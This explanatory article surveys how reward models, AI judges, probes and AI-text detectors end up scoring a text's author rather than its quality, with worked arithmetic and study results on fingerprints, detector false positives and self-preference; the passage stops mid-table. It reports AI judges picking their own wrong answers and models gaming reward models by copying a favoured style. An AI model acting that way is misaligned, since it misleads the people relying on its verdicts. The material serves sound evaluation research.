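# When AI judges score who wrote a text instead of how good it is

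## What does it mean to judge the author instead of the text?

Language models produce far more text than people can read, so developers have other models read much of it. A learned judge is any trained model whose output someone uses as a verdict on a text, for example that one answer is better than another, that a statement is a lie, or that a machine wrote an essay. The property its builders want it to judge, such as correctness, helpfulness or honesty, is its target property. But texts also carry traces of the person or model that produced them. If the good texts in the training data came mostly from one author, a judge can do well by recognising that author, and its builders may not notice until they try it on good texts by other authors or bad texts by that one.

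### Four kinds of learned judge

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. It is commonly used to choose among drafts. A chatbot writes sixteen answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers also use the number to train language models, which gradually shift towards responses that score well. This training can make a chatbot regularly produce the kinds of responses that the reward model overrates.

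An AI judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade. Zheng and colleagues proposed using AI judges to evaluate chatbots in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), and called the method "LLM-as-a-judge". To find out whether its new customer-service bot is better than the old one, a company might have an AI judge compare their answers to several thousand past questions overnight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives three common formats: the judge scores a single response (say from 1 to 10), picks the better of two, or grades a response against a reference answer. The reference helps most on factual tasks, where the judge's knowledge may be unreliable.

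A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes while processing a passage, rather than on the passage's words. Many probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a learned weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. A typical use is monitoring a deployed assistant for deception because, as *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) explains, an output can look harmless when the reasoning behind it is not. To get training data, researchers often run a model with instructions to be honest and again with instructions to deceive, then fit the probe to the difference in activations. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines probes of this type.

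An AI-text detector classifies whether a machine wrote a text; a university might run one on student essays. According to *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025), most detectors treat this as a choice between two classes and look for a boundary between human and machine writing. Some learn the boundary from labelled examples, while others rely on statistics such as how predictable each word is. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) also divides detectors this way. Unlike most other learned judges, detectors should measure a kind of authorship. But "a machine wrote this" is a claim about a whole class of authors, so a detector can fail by learning the habits of the few models or people in its training set.

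### How preference pairs become scores

Most reward models learn from preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one. The usual way to turn such labels into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for contests between two parties that also underlies chess ratings. In words: give every response a positive strength, and the chance that one response beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. In symbols,

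$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

A response of strength 4 should beat a response of strength 1 in four comparisons out of five. Reward models output scores that can be negative as well as positive, so one sets $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ then leaves

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad \text{where } d = r_i - r_j.$$

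The fraction on the right is the logistic function of the score difference $d$, or $\sigma(d)$ for short.

Training adjusts the network to minimize the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which pushes the score of the chosen response above that of the rejected one.

Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Suppose a reward model adds a fixed bonus to everything in author A's style. If A wrote both responses in a pair, the bonus cancels, so training on that pair does nothing to create or remove it. If A wrote only one, the difference includes the full bonus. The source of the rejected responses therefore matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists several possible sources, including the model that wrote the chosen response, an earlier saved version of that model, and human writers, and notes that the choice determines which distinctions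 a reward model can learn. Taking both responses from one source has a drawback, since very similar pairs are expensive to label and their labels are noisy.

### Fingerprints and shortcuts

An authorship fingerprint is a regularity in wording, format or token probabilities that reveals which person or model wrote a text. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models read and write.) A fondness for bulleted lists can be part of one, and so can a stock opening phrase. The regularities in token probabilities are harder to see on the page, and the usual tool for them is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a given model. For a text of $N$ tokens, one takes the probability that the model assigns to the whole text, inverts it and takes the $N$th root:

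$$\text{perplexity}(W) = P(w_1 w_2 \dots w_N)^{-1/N}.$$

Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, and a low value means that the model gives the text a high probability. *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin, illustrates this with a toy language of three colour words. A model that gives every colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on the text "red red red red blue". A model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two colours 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the same text.

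A text's predictability to one model is not enough to identify that model as the author, because plain, common phrasing is predictable to every model. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how predictable a text is to one model, subtracts how predictable it typically is to a panel of other models, and treats the difference as closeness to the first model's style.

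A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the property the model is meant to detect. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. By combining this with the hospital's pneumonia rate, it could predict reasonably well while learning little about pneumonia.

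A fingerprint becomes a shortcut when it predicts the label and the judge's verdicts come to depend on it. Other shortcuts can look like a bias about authors. A judge that favours long answers will favour a wordy model, but this is a length bias, because the judge will favour long answers from anyone else just as much. Builders who mistook it for a bias about authors would try to fix the wrong problem.

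### Detecting an author, preferring an author, and being right to

A judge may have information about who wrote a text without that information affecting its verdict, just as an art historian may recognize a Rubens and still call it a poor one. Researchers use "self-recognition" to mean a judging model's ability to tell its own text from text by people and other models. "Self-preference" is a judge's tendency to choose its own text over another author's. Evidence for self-recognition is not by itself evidence for self-preference, though people often infer one from the other without comment.

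A preference for one author isn't necessarily a mistake. If A's text is better in 80% of pairs, a perfect judge will choose A in 80% of them, even with every trace of authorship removed. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates legitimate self-preference, where the judge chooses its own text and that text is better, from illegitimate or harmful self-preference, where the judge chooses its own text even though the other is better. Telling them apart requires a standard of quality from outside the judge, such as an answer key for mathematics problems or tests for computer code.

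Average rates can hide harmful self-preference, in which a judge picks its own text over a better one. Suppose a judge's texts deserve to win 80% of pairs, and it picks its own text 80% of the time regardless of which text is better. The two rates match, so comparing them shows no bias. Yet the judge still picks its own text in 80% of the pairs where the other text is better.

### A thousand pairs

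Suppose 1,000 training pairs each contain one text by model A and one by model B, and A's text is better in 800 of them. The rule "choose A" can be applied without judging the quality of either text, and it scores 80% on new pairs from the same mix. It scores 50%, the same as chance, if each model's text is better in half the pairs, and 0% if B's text is better in all of them.

Developers usually test a judge on a random slice of the data they collected for training, and that slice shows only the 80%. Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that tests on data of the same kind cannot distinguish a shortcut from the solution the designers intended. Distinguishing them requires data on which the two give different answers.

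Bradley–Terry training can easily learn the rule. If a reward model gives A's texts a fixed bonus $g$ and ignores everything else about them, its average loss is smallest when $\sigma(g) = 0.8$, which makes $g = \ln 4$, or about 1.39. The loss is then 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a model that scores all texts alike. The loss formula doesn't distinguish this improvement from one that came from judging the texts themselves.

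Probes and detectors usually score one text at a time, and the user sets the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Researchers can compare such classifiers without fixing a threshold by using the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The problem with "choose A" also affects this measure. If A wrote every positive example and B every negative one, a classifier that only recognises A has an AUROC of 1, whatever the labels were about.

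Data like that are easy to create by accident. On-policy text is text that the model under study produced, which is how *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) uses the term. Off-policy text comes from anyone else. If a lie detector is trained on a model's own truthful answers and on lies that a person wrote, it can separate the two groups by honesty or by author. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic, writing on its Alignment Science Blog in 2026, mention the related hypothesis that lie detectors have failed to generalise because training on off-policy lies leads them to learn the wrong features.

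### When the author is evidence

A judge can still have good reason to take the author into account. Suppose author A has written the better text in four out of five past pairs with author B, so the odds before reading a new pair are 4 to 1 for A. The judge then reads the new pair and finds evidence that is three times as likely if B's text is better than if A's is. By Bayes' rule, the odds are now 4 to 3 for A. The judge therefore picks A, even though the texts alone favor B, and has about a 57% chance of being right.

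Counting over the 1,000 pairs gives the same result. Suppose reading always yields evidence of this strength, so that the content points to the better text three times in four. Of the 800 pairs in which A's text is better, the content points to A in 600 and to B in 200. Of the 200 in which B's text is better, it points to B in 150 and to A in 50. The content therefore favours B in 350 pairs, but A's text is better in 200 of them. A judge that follows the content alone gets 750 pairs right, while one that lets the authors' record override the content, and so always picks A, gets 800.

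Those 50 extra correct verdicts have a price. To get them, the judge gives up all 150 pairs in which the weaker author did well and the text showed it. With evidence of this strength its verdicts are in fact identical to "choose A", and they fare accordingly when the mix of pairs changes:

| Share of pairs in which A's text is better | Correct when following the content alone | Correct when adding the old 4-to-1 odds |
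|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 20% | 75% | 20% |
| 0% | 75% | 0% |

Using the old odds helps only while A's text is better in more than three quarters of the pairs. The old odds also matter less when the texts themselves give stronger evidence. If that evidence had favoured B by 9 to 1, the final odds would have been 9 to 4 for B, and the judge would have chosen B. So the author affects the judge's choice most when the judge can tell least from the text, as with a long argument it cannot check.

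Whether this is a fault depends on what the verdict is for. Someone who wants the better of two answers, from two models whose records are stable, benefits from the 50 extra correct verdicts. A company that wants to find out whether B has caught up with A does not, because a judge that starts from odds of 4 to 1 for A will partly repeat the company's old belief as if it were a new finding. Using such a judge in training is even harder to defend. A model trained against its score can raise that score by copying A's phrasing without A's accuracy, and the more it does so, the less A's old record applies to texts that look like A's. The pneumonia classifier also used real evidence. A hospital's pneumonia rate does bear on whether a patient there is ill, but the doctor already has that figure and ordered the scan to learn about the patient.

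## How does a text give away its author, and what do AI-text detectors learn?

An AI judge can favour an author only if the text contains features that distinguish that author. Text by language models contains many such features. Many are in common words, punctuation and layout, which have little to do with the text's argument, and quite simple statistics can detect them.

### Counting words and parts of speech

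In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) treated each language model as if it were a human author with its own style. They counted short sequences of words, characters and parts of speech (such as an adjective followed by a noun) in five public datasets of human and machine text. They gave these counts to a gradient-boosting classifier, a standard tool that sums the outputs of many small decision trees.

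The main measure of success was the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are machine-written with the share of machine-written texts that the classifier flags. On a set of student essays, the simple classifier scored 98.7 out of 100, against 96.9 for the best neural network reported for that set. It could also identify which model wrote a text. When the possible authors were humans and two models, its F1 averaged 94 on one dataset and 91 on another.

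Their classifier had mostly learned the habits of one model family, and little about machine writing in general. When they trained it on one model and tested it on a new subject area, with text from the same family, the share of machine texts it caught fell by one percentage point. When they kept the subject areas and switched to another family, the share fell by 62 points. A new subject area sometimes mattered more, though. On a collection of human and ChatGPT answers, leaving the test area out of the training data cut the average F1 from 98.5 to 81.8.

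Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, set the harder task of identifying which of five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3) wrote a given response. They trained a neural classifier on 10,000 responses from each model, and it was right 97.1% of the time on new responses. To find out what in the text identified the model, they altered the responses in various ways and trained the classifier again on each altered version. They did the same with four base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as assistants.

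| What the classifier saw | Five chat models (guessing: 20%) | Four base models (guessing: 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1% | 87.3% |
| No punctuation or formatting | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Formatting only, words masked | 73.1% | 38.5% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% | 38.9% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% | 71.7% |
| Chinese translation | 91.8% | 74.0% |
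| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% | 44.7% |

Shuffling a text's words at random destroys its grammar and argument but lowers the chat-model classifier's score by only about eight points, so most of what identifies a model must be which words it uses and how often. Even very common words help. Claude used "the", "and" and "of" much less than the other four models did. A classifier could also identify the right chat model about half the time from the first token alone, because ChatGPT often began with "certainly" and Claude with a reference to the user's material, such as "based on the text".

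Token probabilities also help identify text written by a model. A language model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its text tends to have low perplexity, often under other models too. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) describes a family of detectors that look for this predictability. However, people also write predictable sentences.

### What survives rewriting

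Sun and colleagues got the 91.4% paraphrase figure above after retraining their classifier on paraphrased text. It shows that the paraphrased text still contains identifying information, but not that a classifier trained on the originals would still find it.

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) removed more cues in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*. They collected responses to 799 prompts from eight models of different families, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Their classifier identified the source of 81% of the raw responses, and 72% after another model had fully paraphrased them. When they also cut words from both ends and stripped formatting, capitals and punctuation, it still identified 56%. They used a simple classifier and far less training text than Sun and colleagues, so a stronger classifier might well identify more.

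How much a text reveals about its author also depends on the task. Modarres and colleagues could attribute 95% of responses that argued a case or gave advice, but only 36% when the prompt asked for a rewrite of an existing text, which leaves the model fewer choices. So when a learned judge compares models, open-ended essays reveal which model wrote them much more than edits of a shared draft do. Fingerprints carry over only partly between languages. A classifier trained on English responses was right 39% of the time on Chinese ones.

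Fingerprints can also pass from one model to another through training data. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, and the accuracy of telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance. When they fine-tuned copies of one base model on responses by two different models, a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. The copying is incomplete, however. Modarres and colleagues looked at three pairs in which a smaller model had learned from a larger one, and could tell the two apart in 75% to nearly 100% of cases.

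General-purpose models can now do this kind of attribution without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave several of them a single text, with no list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of those from eight other developers. It rarely named the exact version. It also attributed nearly all texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude, which fits Anthropic's reports that Moonshot had trained on Claude's output. So the kind of model people use as an AI judge can often tell which company's model wrote a text. Separate evidence is needed on whether it recognises its own text in particular, and whether that affects its verdicts.

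### Why assistants are easy to recognise

Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further to follow instructions and to produce answers that people or reward models rate highly. This favours a much narrower range of writing than the web text the model first learned from.

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions to isolate the effect of post-training. Both continued the same human-written openings, and the comparison includes only continuations of similar length. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations as AI-written and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero, a competing detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively.

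They then looked for the difference inside the models by subtracting the base model's average activations during writing from the post-trained model's. They treated the result as a direction and removed the part of the post-trained model's activations along it while the model wrote again. The share of texts that Pangram flagged fell by 73 to 98 percentage points in eight of eleven models, but by less than six points in two others. Removing random directions had no such effect. They had used Pangram to help choose which layer's direction to remove, so its figures probably overstate the method's effect, but two other detectors also flagged fewer texts from every model.

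Text from base models can still be identified, however. Sun and colleagues could tell four base models apart 87% of the time, and *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports a detector that classified text from the base version of OLMo-3 with 97.3% accuracy and text from some of its post-trained versions perfectly. Pangram's low detection rate on base models may mostly reflect its commercial focus, since few people write essays with a base model.

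McGovern and colleagues found that chat models were easier to detect than base models, even though the chat models used parts of speech in slightly more human proportions. A model can be close to the human average and still be detectable because its writing varies less than people's does. Post-training also links machine style to high reward, closely enough that some researchers use reward models as detectors, as in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026).

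### Detectors that learn their training set

An AI-text detector should recognise machine writing in general, but its training set contains only some models' answers to certain prompts, along with human texts from certain sources. The detector can learn to rely on features of those models, prompts or sources that don't distinguish machine from human writing elsewhere.

In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) varied the model, the prompt style and the kind of material one at a time. They used seven models, six prompt styles and four kinds of material (scientific abstracts, news, product reviews, and answers to questions), and matched each machine text with a human one on the same topic. They deleted obvious giveaways such as "Certainly!" and bulleted lists. Each detector was trained on a single combination and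 classified new text of the same kind almost perfectly.

Most changes of prompt did little to reduce detectors' accuracy. The exception was a prompt that included three human texts as examples, which lowered accuracy to between 80% and 89%. Detectors trained on text by Qwen or Solar models also did worse on text by Llama. The largest loss came from a change of material. Detectors trained on abstracts were right as little as 57% of the time on news, where chance is 50%. Those trained on reviews or answers did better on news, so part of the problem may be that abstracts are an unusual kind of writing. Xia and colleagues looked for an explanation in 80 linguistic features, such as verb tense and pronoun use. Several were related to how well detectors transferred between models, but no relationship with transfer between kinds of material remained once they corrected for the number of features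 tested.

The generating model's settings can also affect detection. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) tested 37 ways of drawing words from a model's probabilities. Changing only the penalty for repeating words could lower a detector's AUROC from nearly 1 to about 0, at which point the detector ranks human texts as more machine-like than machine-written ones.

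Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, argue that many detectors learn "dataset artefacts", meaning accidents of how somebody assembled the corpus. They trained four classifiers on 30 readable features, such as sentence length and the number of paragraphs, using two competition datasets. PAN contains essays, news and fiction, with much of its human text taken from old books. COLING covers a broader mix that includes student essays, peer reviews and scientific papers. The F1 scores were as follows:

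| Classifier | Trained and tested on PAN | Trained on PAN, tested on COLING | Trained and tested on COLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.3 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| XGBoost | 96.9 | 67.2 | 78.5 |
| Random forest | 95.8 | 74.9 | 80.3 |
| Logistic regression | 95.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 |

Every classifier's score drops by about 20 points or more from the first column to the second. The support vector machine trained on PAN does about as well on COLING as the one trained on COLING itself (third column), so its drop seems to come from COLING being harder. Only XGBoost does much worse on COLING when trained on PAN than when trained on COLING.

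The COLING scores are also worse than they look. Pudasaini and colleagues examined the errors of their best classifier there, a random forest, on 10,000 texts, 6,280 of them machine-written. Labeling every text machine-written would have given an F1 of about 77. The random forest scored only slightly higher, and did so by flagging 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts (74%) as machine-written.

The features that drove the verdicts provide better evidence for the artefact explanation. Pudasaini and colleagues identified them using SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features that contributed to it. The variety of parts of speech mattered most on PAN, and the number of paragraphs mattered most on COLING. The COLING texts that the random forest correctly called human had a median of 17 paragraphs. The machine-written texts it correctly identified and the human texts it wrongly flagged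 both had a median of one, so a person could change such a detector's score by deleting line breaks.

The training corpus also determined which new models' texts the classifiers missed. The best PAN classifier missed 23% of texts by GPT-5.2 and under 1% of those by Gemini 3 Pro, while the best COLING classifier missed 3% and 18%, respectively. Combining four PAN classifiers raised the average F1 on a third, unseen corpus from 64 to 95. Features like these apparently carry some signal that transfers, but cues that don't transfer can obscure it in a single classifier.

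### Human writers flagged as machines

In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays by non-native speakers for the TOEFL, an English-language exam. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), the detectors labelled more than half of these essays AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had unusually low perplexity, probably because writers with a smaller vocabulary make more predictable choices. To check this, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and the detectors then flagged far fewer of them. When the American essays were simplified, the detectors flagged more of them.

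Two groups of essays can differ in topic and task as well as in the writers' English. Park and colleagues therefore compared each manuscript before and after a human editor had worked on it. They obtained 135,389 documents by non-native speakers from an editing company and ran 13 openly available detectors on both versions. On documents from before ChatGPT, the share of unedited texts flagged as AI ranged from 0% for one detector to 100% for another. The highest rates arose partly because the researchers converted all scores to a common scale and used the same cut-off for every detector. Comparing the two versions of a document avoids most of this problem. Editing reduced MAGE's false positive rate from 17% to 8% but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25% to 32%. The authors and the content were the same, so the detectors must have been responding to style, and they differed in which style they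 classified as human.

According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin responded to the 2023 study by reporting a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. The paper also mentions anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic writing for AI writing.

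### How good the best detectors are

OpenAI released its own detector in January 2023. By the company's figures, it caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. At those rates, if a university had run it on 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them machine-written, it would have flagged 260 machine-written essays and 810 human ones, so about three-quarters of the flagged essays would have been written by people.

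The best current detectors are far better than this. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram's developer, tested detectors on 9,687 English texts that they could be confident were written by people. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of them, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which they had only prompted to detect AI text, flagged one. Both caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts in the wider collection. At those rates, the university would catch about 970 of its 1,000 machine-written essays and falsely accuse perhaps one student or none.

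Other studies have found much the same. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false-positive rates for Pangram and GPTZero on application essays from before ChatGPT, counting only the label "AI" and not "mixed". In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the two detectors made no mistakes on 200 human texts. That sample is small, and a detector with a true error rate of 1.5% would still make no mistakes on 200 texts about one time in twenty. But the result is consistent with the other findings, and detectors like these should not be judged by the figures from 2023. An overall false-positive rate so close to zero leaves little room for a much higher rate among any large group of writers.

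Desai and colleagues also checked whether the models were using dates as a shortcut, since Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes explained that a text must be human because it contained a date from before modern chatbots. The researchers replaced every year in 190 documents with 2026. For each of three leading models, this changed at most four verdicts on authorship, no more than rerunning the same prompt did. The dates therefore had hardly any influence on the verdicts, even when the explanations cited them.

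Detectors still struggle with texts that mix human and AI writing and with AI texts disguised as human. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on human-written abstracts that AI had lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero 38% to 49%, although neither had flagged any of the unedited abstracts from 2013 to 2015. When texts were rewritten to make AI writing look human, the detectors caught fewer than 4%.

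### What "a machine wrote this" leaves open

Whether a detector is wrong to flag a lightly edited abstract depends on what its user wants to know. Desai and colleagues distinguish a text's prose from its ideas (its claims, events and organisation), either of which can come from a person or a machine. If a researcher has a chatbot polish a finished paper and a student has one invent an essay, a detector of machine prose may flag both. Definitions of "machine prose" also vary. Some of the datasets that Desai and colleagues used count any human text that has passed through a language model, including versions in which the model changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram requires more editing than that.

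Whether a writer was dishonest depends not only on who wrote the text but also on what the rules allowed and what the writer claimed. In May 2026, people accused the author of a story entered for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and was widely mocked for doing so. The author was later cleared of misconduct, and the story won the overall prize. Desai and colleagues think *Granta* was only a few months too early in trusting a model with the question. They may be right about authorship, but judging misconduct would still have required knowing the competition's rules and how the author had worked.

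Flag rates for whole groups can be misread in the same way. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that Pangram flagged 2% of recent chemistry abstracts and 27% of recent theology abstracts. Nobody knows how many of these authors had used AI, or for what, so the gap cannot show that theologians cheat more than chemists.

Machine authorship also doesn't show whether a text is good. A model's correct and incorrect answers can share the same favourite words and layout. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the classifier still identified the right model for 89% of responses after their words were shuffled, when they no longer contained an answer that could be right or wrong.

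## How much do AI judges favour their own writing?

The simplest way to measure self-preference is to have a model compare its own answers with other models' and count how often it picks its own. But this win rate also rises when the model's answers are better. Since 2025, researchers have found several ways to separate favouritism from quality, which has lowered their estimates of self-preference, though some models still show a sizeable one.

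### What win rates mix together

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a raw comparison can mislead. Judges from four model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared the same pairs of answers, making 9,312 judgments in all. No judge was given its own answers, so the study measures favouritism towards a family, but the same arithmetic applies to self-preference.

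The researchers first compared how often each judge picked its own family's answers with how often it picked the others'. The gap was 16 percentage points for Qwen and about zero for Yi, but this measure closely tracked how good each family's answers were (correlation 0.95). The researchers then kept the answers the same and changed the judge. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the wins, while the other judges gave them 54.4%. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, while the other judges gave them 42.1%. Both judges therefore favoured their own family by 7.6 percentage points. The Yi judge had seemed neutral only because the other judges rated Yi's answers below average.

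### Questions with a known answer

Another way to account for quality is to use questions with an answer key. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used 500 maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions of fact (MMLU) and short programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents, ranging from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, because many judges favour whichever answer comes first. If it picked a different winner each time, the researchers counted a tie.

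Models that were better at a task picked their own answers more often, and the answers they picked were usually correct. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer to a maths problem that only one of the two models had solved, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time on maths problems and 73% of the time on MMLU.

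The 97% and the 86% can both be true because they are shares of different totals. Suppose a judge solved 950 of 1,000 such problems and its opponent solved the other 50. If the judge picks itself in 930 of the 950 and in 43 of the 50, its rate of harmful self-preference is 86%. But 930 of its 973 votes for itself, or 96%, are correct. Stronger models tended to have higher rates of harmful self-preference, at least on maths and MMLU, but they had fewer problems where it could occur.

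A high rate of this kind isn't enough to show that the judge favours itself, because a judge is least able to mark the problems it gets wrong. If a model consistently calculates 7 × 8 as 54, it will write 54 and later choose an answer of 54 over an answer of 56, whoever wrote them.

### Gold judgments for open questions

Most questions people ask chatbots have no answer key, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) compare the answers and took the majority verdict as the "gold" judgment. The DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge, is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the gold judges give them.

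For example, Qwen2.5-72B if anything underrated itself against Llama-3.1-70B. It gave itself 52.3% of the wins, while the gold judges gave it 54.5%. Llama, judging the same answers, gave Qwen 50.0%, so the two models' scores alone would suggest slight favouritism by one or the other.

The paper expresses the score with the Bradley–Terry formula. If $\delta$ is the true difference in quality between the two answers and $b$ is the bonus that the judge adds to its own, then

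$$\text{DBG} = \text{average of } \big[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\big].$$

The same bonus changes the win rate more when the answers are close in quality. A bonus of 1 raises a deserved win rate of 50% to 73%, but one of 95% only to 98%. Two judges with the same bonus may therefore get different DBG scores just because they face different opponents.

On AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions for chatbots, larger models had much lower scores. Against Llama-3.1-70B, the smallest Qwen2.5 model (half a billion parameters) scored 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. The team used 500 prompts, which leaves a sampling error of roughly two points, so the 2.1 may be due to chance.

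The gold judges make mistakes too. They agreed with human annotators on 74% of 100 pairs, compared with the roughly 54% expected by chance from two raters with the same overall win rates. Random errors push the gold win rate towards 50%, which makes strong models look more self-preferring than they are and weak models less. Systematic errors are also possible. The team chose gold judges from different model lines than the tested models, but Google makes both Gemini, a gold judge, and Gemma, one of the tested families.

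### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

One of the two 2025 papers found more harmful self-preference in stronger models, and the other found less bias in larger ones. A formula from Roytburg and colleagues explains how both can be true.

Let Acc be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better. Call the share of the remaining pairs in which the judge nevertheless picks itself the harmful rate, $h$. The deserved rate, $d$, is how often it picks itself when its own answer is better. Overall, the judge picks itself in a share $\text{Acc}\cdot d + (1-\text{Acc})\cdot h$ of the pairs. Subtracting the share it deserved to win leaves

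$$\text{bias} = (1-\text{Acc})\cdot h \;-\; \text{Acc}\cdot(1-d).$$

The first term is credit that the judge's answers did not earn, and the second is credit that they earned but did not get.

Suppose a judge's answer is better in 700 of 1,000 pairs. With a harmful rate of 0.5 and a deserved rate of 0.9, it picks itself in 150 of the 300 pairs it should lose and 630 of the 700 it should win. That is 780 pairs in total, 80 more than it should pick, so its bias is 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.08. If it had picked itself in only 550 of the 700 pairs it should win, the two terms would have cancelled and its average bias would have been zero, despite harmful self-preference in 150 of the pairs it should lose.

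A small model that deserves to win 10% of its pairs and picks winners by coin toss would have a bias of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.40. A large model that deserves to win 90%, with a harmful rate of 0.86 and a deserved rate of 0.99, would have a bias of about 0.08. The small model's overall bias is higher even though it picks at random and its harmful rate is only 0.5. The smallest Qwen model's DBG score of 41.7 points is about what coin tosses would produce if the gold judges gave that model 8% of the wins.

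### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

A fair measure therefore has to allow for how badly the judge does on hard questions when its own answer isn't involved. Roytburg and colleagues do this with a control that works as follows:

1. Take a question on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference model's answer, according to an answer key or gold judges.
2. Have the judge compare the two answers in both orders, and record the average probability it gives to its own.
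3. Find another model whose answer to the same question was also worse than the reference answer.
4. Put that answer in place of the judge's own and repeat the comparison. If several models qualify, average their results.
5. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average the differences over all such questions.

If the judge cannot solve the question, its own wrong answer and someone else's should fool it about equally, and the difference should be near zero. A positive difference means that the judge supports its own wrong answer more.

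The team repeated four earlier sets of experiments in this way, with 37,448 comparisons. The table below gives some of the results. The first and last columns come from the paper, and the middle column is the difference between them.

| Judge and task | Support for its own worse answer | Support for another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
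| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4, CNN news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

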